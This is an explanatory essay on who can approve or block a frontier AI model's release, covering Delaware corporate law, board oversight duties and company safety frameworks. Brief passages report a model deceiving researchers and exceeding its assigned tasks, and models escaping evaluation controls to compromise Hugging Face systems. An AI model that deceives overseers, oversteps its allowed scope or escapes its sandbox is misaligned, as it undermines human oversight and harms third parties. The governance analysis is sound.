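# Who Approves a Frontier AI Model's Release: Boards, Chief Executives and Outside Bodies

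## Release decisions and who can make them

A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, must decide whether each one is safe enough to release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced that decision in September 2026 over a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was due to launch in October and was to be a major improvement on one released only weeks before, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it, so OpenAI held it back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

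The decision is harder when the chief executive wants to ship. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has promised customers delivery and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma asks who can insist on the delay and whether it would survive the chief executive's objection. The OpenAI case doesn't answer that, and neither does a broader pause at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models. When managers choose to hold a model back, their decision doesn't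 show who could have stopped them from releasing it.

### From training run to open weights

Before a company sells a model, it makes several decisions that carry risk. The earliest is whether to continue training. Much of a current model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's decision to halt this kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and to keep its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

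Part of the reason was an accident during OpenAI's own testing, described in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, got past the controls around them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, a good deal of both in OpenAI's case, but the developer can restart the run, whereas nobody can undo a break-in at another company.

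The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased system it called Model 2 to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before it deploys them internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. Staff can give a model access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of its successors. The company can cut off that access quickly, but it then has to find out what the model did in the meantime.

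OpenAI distinguishes between the same stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It relies on sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have the model.

Release can begin with limited access, in which the developer admits selected users, perhaps security firms or trusted customers. The developer knows who they are and can close their accounts. General release opens the model to anyone through an app or a programming interface. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers from training that determine how it behaves, on computers it controls, so it can still add safeguards or switch the model off. Reversing the release is harder at this stage because customers have built products on the model, and users keep whatever they have already obtained from it,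 such as working attack code.

A developer cannot reverse an open-weight release. It can stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with modest computing power can train the safeguards out of those copies. The power to object to an open-weight release is therefore useful only before the release, whereas a board that learns about a hosted model a week late can still have it withdrawn.

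### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, but ordinarily do not vote on its products. The directors, acting as a board, hold ultimate authority over the business and owe the company legal duties in using it. They appoint the officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company from day to day.

A board that meets several times a year cannot run a technology company, so it delegates tasks and powers to small committees of directors or leaves them to the company's officers. Officers decide whether to release a model, as they would a new phone, unless a law, the company's charter or a board resolution provides otherwise. If no such rule gives directors a say in the decision, they have to establish one.

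Some AI developers depart from the standard arrangement by operating as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale. This corporate structure allows directors to accept lost revenue for the sake of safety, but it does not specify when they should, and it gives nobody a veto.

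Dual-class shares change who elects the directors. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning a tenth of the shares. Stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" if one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from some of their governance rules. In Anthropic's unusual version, a single share, held by a company belonging to its seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits.

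### Safety frameworks

A company's safety framework links these corporate forms, which are not specific to AI, to the release of a model. The framework is a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what must be true before it releases a model. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and still describes it as voluntary. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks have become a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. That has made them less voluntary. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

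OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of such a policy. It covers risks of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capability in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity.

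Under the same document, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board "provides oversight". Most frameworks have some provision of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates frontier models, lists accountability among the usual contents, along with conditions for halting development and procedures for changing the policy. Those procedures matter because the company that has to obey the framework can usually rewrite it itself. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026.

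### Six powers behind the word "oversight"

The word "oversight" is a poor guide to who can stop a release. Two months before the framework, OpenAI (2025) had described the same board committee, its Safety and Security Committee, in far more definite terms, as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Anthropic has a board safety and risk committee that, in Sharma's summary of the share filing, "helps oversee" model safety. That phrase could mean any of six different powers, so it is unclear whether the committee can block anything.

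| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be informed | See test results, plans and incidents | The release is unaffected |
| To advise | Recommend for or against | The decider goes by other advice |
| To approve | Let the release go ahead | There is no release |
| To veto or delay | Stop a release that would otherwise go ahead | The release goes ahead |
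| To override | Proceed despite an objection, or reverse another body's decision | The objection or decision stands |
| To appoint or remove | Choose the people who decide | The same people go on deciding |

Approval and veto powers can both stop a release, but they differ in who has to act. An executive who needs approval must bring the evidence to the approver and wait. A body with only a veto must notice the problem, get the evidence and object in time, often when everyone else has been working towards a launch date for months. The veto is therefore almost useless unless the body also has a right to information.

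Before the board approves a launch, Sharma would have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, covering which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the people who hold the veto will be very reluctant to use it.

Companies grant the power to advise more readily than any other. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this power. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside, and their power is more or less the same. An adviser with a good reputation can be hard to ignore, especially one who is free to publish, but someone else still makes the decision.

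Companies are often vague about who may override a decision. OpenAI's leadership exercises a mild form of override when it rejects a recommendation from its advisory group. A stronger form exists at Anthropic, where the founders and employees acting together can overrule the company's independent trust, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Sharma proposes that any override of a pause should name the person responsible and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

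The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's board, but an ordinary release doesn't need its approval. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. In April 2026, Anthropic amended the policy to entitle the trustees to regular briefings. They have a right of approval, shared with the board, only when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk that other developers already create.

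In every other case, trustees who think a release is a mistake can complain to the directors or replace them. The new directors would then have to give the chief executive an order or appoint a new chief executive. The board's own authority over releases is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a question. Replacing directors might work against a hosted model that the company could still withdraw, or against a pattern of careless releases over a year, but it is much too slow to stop a launch only days away.

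### Who should hold the power

Supporters of executive discretion would leave the decision with the chief executive, who has the test results, the technical staff and the ability to act within hours. Those who favour a board veto want directors who are not running the launch to be able to stop it, since everyone below the chief executive depends on him for their job. Others would give the power to an independent trust, arguing that directors also answer to shareholders and that only people with no financial stake in the company can be relied on to accept a decision that loses it money. Supporters of an outside authority argue that a regulator or another body beyond the company's control should have to agree, because the public bears much of the risk and has no say under the other arrangements. OpenAI has moved slightly towards this last position by calling for stronger public institutions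 to conduct evaluations before deployment, though evaluating a model does not in itself give an institution the power to stop its release.

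## What corporate law asks of directors and executives

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic as Delaware corporations, gives the decision to the board by default. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors manage the company's business, or other people manage it under their direction, unless the charter provides otherwise. The board can therefore leave releases to the officers. The code requires a board vote on some decisions, such as a merger, but not on product releases. A chief executive can thus release a model capable of writing attack code without the directors ever considering it, unless they have reserved the decision.

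A board can pass a single resolution requiring its consent before any model above a stated level of capability ships, or giving that power to a committee. Section 141(c) allows a committee to exercise nearly all the board's powers, and a committee can consist of one director. Only directors can sit on it, so a company cannot give the board's authority to an outside scientist by making her a committee member. She can advise, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely on her in good faith if they chose her with reasonable care. The law also lets boards act quickly, since directors can meet by telephone, or act without meeting if they all consent in writing.

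A board majority can repeal the resolution just as quickly. A committee cannot protect its powers by writing them into the bylaws, because section 141(c) bars committees from amending bylaws. A charter provision is harder to change, since that ordinarily takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board. Even then, whoever controls most of the shareholder votes can usually remove the directors without giving a reason.

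Directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the board's rule. In April 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, upheld such a dismissal in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026). Arthur Demoulas was chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Three outside directors formed a committee that excluded his remaining ally on the board, then suspended Demoulas and later fired him. The judge, J. Travis Laster, found that Demoulas had run the shops well but had stubbornly resisted oversight. In 2012 Demoulas had told directors, "There's only one boss in the company." Laster held that the three directors had acted in good faith and could consider more than the business results.

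An earlier board fired Demoulas in 2014, but its legal authority helped it much less. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Demoulas returned as chief executive after he and his sisters bought out the relatives who had removed him.

### The business judgment rule

Laster decided the Market Basket case under the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. A shareholder must rebut that presumption before a judge will review the decision itself. Carelessness alone rarely rebuts it, because Delaware requires gross negligence, which in corporate cases means something close to recklessness.

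Suppose a board spends an afternoon reviewing a model's test results, hears the safety team ask for a delay and the chief executive ask for a launch, and votes to launch. If the model then helps someone attack a power grid and the directors are sued over the vote, they would very probably win, provided they had no personal stake in the launch. They would have the same protection if they had voted for the delay and the company had lost a quarter's sales. A board earns this protection mainly by following a proper process, whether it votes to launch or to delay.

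### Blue Bell and the oversight duty

The business judgment rule does not protect directors who never consider a risk, because they have made no judgment. Their failure falls under the oversight duty, which comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags* sets out the two ways to plead a breach. Either the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by not responding to red flags. Many charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that these directors can still face an oversight claim. A breach of the oversight duty is a form of disloyalty, which such clauses do not excuse.

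The leading modern example is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream manufacturer. The outbreak killed three people in early 2015. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. It ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on terms that diluted its shareholders, one of whom sued. Chief Justice Strine took these facts from the shareholder's complaint, as a court does when it decides whether a case may go ahead.

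Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider near the ingredients. Managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The directors met on 29 January 2014, within days of two positive reports from an outside laboratory, but their minutes contain nothing about listeria. Sanitation came up once that year, in September, when a manager told them an audit had gone well. The directors met again on 19 February 2015, the day the company took a swab that tested positive, and again did not discuss listeria. They first discussed it two days after the first recall, and left the response to management.

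In their defence, the directors pointed to safety manuals, outside audits and regular government inspections, and said managers had reported to them on "operational issues". Strine found that this showed managers were following standard rules, at least nominally, but not that the board had any system for hearing about food safety. He considered food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold, in effect, one product. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, without deciding whether the directors were liable.

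Most such claims fail. Strine quoted the *Caremark* court's description of oversight liability as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The shareholder must prove bad faith, not just that the company's controls worked badly. Judges have dismissed claims against the directors of a bank that paid $50 million in fines, of General Motors after customers died, and of Citigroup after it lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had a committee, regular reports or outside auditors.

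An oversight claim is normally a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must therefore also first show reason to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide impartially whether to sue. At Blue Bell, that meant raising doubt about eight directors, and the lower court found it for only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him. A founder who fills a board with old friends may therefore make it easier for shareholders to sue, though they still have to prove bad faith.

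Officers also have a duty of oversight. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Laster (2023) let a claim proceed against the company's global head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information, report red flags upward and deal with those in their own areas. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith. About five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023), Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

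At an AI company, the ruling matters most for whoever runs safety. Directors may rely in good faith on an officer they have no reason to doubt, so a head of safety who deliberately keeps alarming test results from the board is more exposed to liability than the directors who never saw them.

### Model safety under the same test

Delaware's courts have not clearly defined what is mission critical, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. In one pattern it finds in the cases, the mission-critical issue is a legal requirement central to a company's single line of business, and a breach could threaten the company's ability to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic come close to this description because they sell little besides models and services built on them. Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising, could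 argue that a model is one product among many.

A plaintiff would have more difficulty pointing to a legal requirement. The Citigroup directors escaped liability for an enormous business risk, and much of the danger in an AI model could also look like business risk, at least until it breaks a law. The new rules in California and Europe help the plaintiff, because a developer that departs from its published safety framework may now be breaking the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the Blue Bell comparison more broadly, to any company that runs increasingly on AI agents and has no system for bringing their risks to the board, but says only that such a board "may be" in a comparable position. The comparison seems considerably stronger for a company whose main product is the model.

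According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), if model safety is mission critical, the board needs its own system for monitoring it and cannot rely on whatever managers choose to report. The gaps in Blue Bell's oversight suggest what an adequate system would include.

| Missing at Blue Bell | Counterpart at a frontier developer |
| --- | --- |
| A board committee for food safety | A board committee responsible for model safety |
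| A rule that managers must report to the board | A rule that managers must send the committee test results, incidents and objections from safety staff |
| A regular place on the board's agenda | A review each quarter, and before a major release or internal deployment |
| The bad reports as well as the good ones | The unfavourable results themselves, as well as management's summary |
| Minutes that show discussion | Minutes that record what directors asked and what they decided |

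A court would probably accept much less. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, which makes it hard to claim that either board has no system. A plaintiff would more likely have to show that the directors ignored a warning.

Under Laster's opinion in the McDonald's case, a claim that directors ignored warning signs requires facts suggesting that they knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously did nothing, and that their failure was sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith. Boeing's directors faced a claim partly because, according to The D&O Diary, they failed to act after a fatal crash in 2018. An AI company's directors would face a serious case if safety staff told them at two successive meetings that a released model was helping users build malware, in breach of the company's framework and the law, and they moved on to the next item both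 times.

A disputed test result in the week before a launch would be a much weaker red flag. Directors who ask for an explanation and accept it have responded, even if they were wrong to accept it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was plainly a red flag, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. A shareholder could argue that the pause was too short, but that would be challenging the quality of the response, and such challenges lose.

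The oversight duty therefore requires directors to keep themselves informed, but not to approve releases or hold a veto. Fan and Nguyen, who compare the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Such a committee could stop a release only if the amendment or the company gave it that power.

### Giving up revenue for the public's sake

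The directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains. Directors can usually justify holding back a dangerous model under this rule, because a disaster would cost the company money. The decision is harder to justify when the harm would fall on outsiders and the company would probably still profit.

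Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost a company $300 million in sales and mainly benefit people who will never be its customers. A conventional corporation's board would have to justify the delay by some benefit to shareholders, such as a better reputation for the company. A public benefit corporation's board could say openly that it was accepting the loss to protect the public. Section 365(b) would protect that decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

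The same protection covers directors who weigh the same interests and decide to launch. (OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule for safety decisions, in which they are to consider only the company's mission.)

The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon*. The court found that rule inconsistent with the balancing duty of public benefit corporation directors, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). The board of an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation could therefore reject the highest bidder because it thought that bidder was careless about safety. The decision gives informed, disinterested boards significant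 protection, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

The public cannot enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a company valued at $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of shares if it were private but only $2 million if it were listed.

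If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, far more investors could sue. There is no reason to expect them to favor caution, since investors can also sue because the board gave too much weight to the public and too little to profit. The Delaware Code allows a charter to add some outside scrutiny by requiring the company to publish its periodic statement on its public benefit or obtain third-party certification.

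### How much a board can sign away

A plan to let someone other than the directors make the final decision on releases must account for section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the company. The investment bank Moelis & Company had signed an agreement that required its founder's consent before the board took various actions. In February 2024 Laster held that parts of the agreement were invalid because market practice could not override the statute. The legislature responded that year with section 122(18), which lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a). Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the contract's terms must be ones the company could lawfully have put in its charter and must not violate other mandatory law.

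The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late. Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro (2026) explain in *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* that the shareholder had waited nearly nine years. The terms were voidable rather than void because Moelis could lawfully have put them in its charter, according to JD Supra, so the delay barred the suit. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a), but that hardly matters for new agreements, which section 122(18) now governs.

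A founder who owns shares can therefore obtain a contractual right to approve releases, or a right to be asked before the board delays one. An independent safety institute that owns no shares cannot rely on section 122(18). The safest place for its veto is the charter, where section 141(a) expressly allows exceptions. But section 141(a) transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so an institute that took over the release decision could owe the company many of the duties a director owes.

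### Controlling shareholders and the move to other states

Delaware also changed its rules for controlling shareholders in March 2025, through SB 21. Shareholders count as controlling if they hold most of the votes, can choose most of the directors, or have at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority and power equivalent in practice to a majority holder's. The act protects a deal between a controlling shareholder and the company from most legal challenges if it is fair or is approved by either disinterested directors on a committee or disinterested shareholders. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the state's highest court upheld these provisions on 27 February 2026.

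SB 21's approval procedures would apply if a founder wanted cheap early access to a model for another company he owned. They would not ordinarily apply to the model's public release, because all shareholders profit from it alike. A founder could therefore press for a hasty launch without following them. He also would not owe damages as controlling shareholder for carelessness alone, because the act limits his liability in that role to disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality and improper personal gain.

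The act also narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect, largely to formal papers such as board minutes. The Blue Bell plaintiff built his case on such papers, so a similar suit is still possible. Shareholders would find it harder to get emails among engineers about a worrying test.

Delaware passed these changes while it was trying to stop companies from leaving. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* describes several high-profile departures. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Nevada, another common destination, generally holds directors and officers personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block derivative suits from shareholders who own less than a set percentage of the shares, up to 3%. At a company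 worth $1 trillion, shareholders could need $30 billion of stock to bring a case like Blue Bell's.

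## Approval by the chief executive

Delaware law lets a board leave release decisions to the company's officers. OpenAI has written that arrangement into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which gives the final decision on a launch to "OpenAI Leadership". OpenAI defines this as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. Whoever makes the decision also accepts the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

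### From test scores to a launch

The procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights, and AI agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than anything before them. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior people from across the company, decides whether the procedure applies.

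Staff begin with automated tests, and for each one they set in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a danger threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, on its most powerful settings. They still treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more from the model. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.

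The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside specialists. It considers the test scores along with everything else it knows, including how good the tests were. This leaves a lot to judgement, which can favour caution. For example, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

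Staff write a Safeguards Report for a model over a threshold. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. If the danger is biological, staff might argue that the model refuses to help, and cite the results of tests in which experts tried to break the refusals. The advisory group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

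The chief executive can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a launch by failing to finish its review. The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to bring in fresh perspectives. A member who keeps advising against launches can also lose her seat when her term ends, without anyone having to dismiss her.

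The chief executive also controls the resources for this work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework would not have prevented such a reorganisation, because it sets no minimum staff for the assessments.

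The board's role comes last. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee about a launch beforehand or wait for its answer, so it gives the board no right of approval. An agreement with two state attorneys general has since given the committee the power to halt a release. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches.

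### The unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI published this version, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it built one. In the meantime, if a model reached Critical, the company had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattack for Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

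OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify" its safety practices for training runs. In mid-November Stokel-Walker wrote that Altman or his delegate makes the final decision, as in the 2025 text. OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra by the end of that month.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them, although its framework had envisaged standards written in advance. The report is right about the order of events, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke its own rule. The company had to specify safeguards for a Critical model, but not necessarily in the framework, which it had only said it "expected" to update in time. It described safeguards for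 Astra publicly before the release.

Changes to the framework follow the same process as launches. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The person who approves a model can therefore also approve a change to the standard it has to meet, though the board can reverse the decision.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older document does not list as dangers. But it mainly applies to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases,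 where a model might get around the company's oversight.

The document adds little on who decides. A model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI must write down why it is acceptable and what might change that conclusion. For the approver, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which again points to the chief executive. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes, but OpenAI does not say that they can stop a launch. OpenAI presents material changes to the document to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and publishes its reasons for the changes within 30 days.

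Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It objects that OpenAI no longer has a duty to halt development at the Critical level, and that outside testing is now something OpenAI "may" seek. The second complaint is a little unfair, since OpenAI had promised outside testing only if it thought a launch warranted it and suitable testers were available. OpenAI maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

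The more serious problem is that the release procedure is hard to enforce. OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it fails to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, but the detailed procedure is in the Preparedness Framework. A chief executive who launched a model without waiting for the advisory group would depart from normal practice under the Preparedness Framework, but would not break its terms. A regulator would also have trouble finding a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework, which says only that the group's recommendations inform the written justification.

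### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI identifies the office that approves a release. The frameworks that three competitors published in 2025 were vaguer, but all three companies revise these policies, and later editions may name someone.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model at a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate" governance body approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The February 2025 edition listed the company's AGI Safety Council, then led by co-founder Shane Legg, as one example of such a body. This is a full approval right, since the release cannot go ahead until the body acts, but the body's members are colleagues of the people who want to launch.

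Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* left the decision to senior leaders, whom it did not identify. But it limited their choices, because Meta committed not to release a model it judged high-risk and to stop developing one it judged critical.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, before the company became part of SpaceX, relied more on numbers. A model could ship if it answered fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, and if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers without saying that any of them could stop a launch.

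| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | What reaches the board | What the company leaves unsaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Reports on request; the board can reverse a decision | Whether the board must know before launch |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | No stated role | Which body decides, and whether the chief executive can overrule it |
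| Meta (2025) | Internal experts and some outside ones | Unnamed senior leaders | No stated role | Who the leaders are, and what happens if they disagree |
| xAI (2025) | Staff, using numerical tests | Nobody named | No stated role | Who may waive a failed test |

A numerical limit that an executive can't change leaves him less room to argue that a bad result is acceptable. But the limit is only as good as the test, and a model that lies 45% of the time would have passed xAI's test.

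### Information, speed and one person to blame

Supporters of executive discretion argue that the chief executive knows more about the model than the directors do. The chief executive manages the staff who ran the tests, and can question an engineer who doubts a result and get an answer the same afternoon. Directors see a summary, usually written by managers.

A chief executive can know more than the board and still know too little. OpenAI did not have the models that broke into Hugging Face under the monitoring that might have caught them, because it had underestimated what they could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in Constantin's report. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain adds that the company realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging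 Face had disclosed it. Outside directors would probably have done no better with the same reports. The episode suggests that whoever decides needs better monitoring and direct contact with the staff who see problems first, which a board committee could also have.

The argument from speed has better support. In August, after several days of test results, OpenAI reached a conclusion one night and began a partial pause the next day. A committee of part-time directors might have acted as quickly, but its members would have had to set aside all their other work.

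Speed is mostly an argument for letting a chief executive stop a release alone. Companies plan the launch of a major model for months, so waiting a few days for someone else's consent adds little to the timetable. The exception is an urgent repair, when a model already in use is doing harm and the replacement is ready. A company could let the chief executive approve repairs and order delays alone, but require someone else's approval as well for a new model.

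Supporters of approval by the chief executive also value having one person to hold responsible. A chief executive who approves a dangerous model cannot shift the blame to others, as committee members can by saying they relied on each other.

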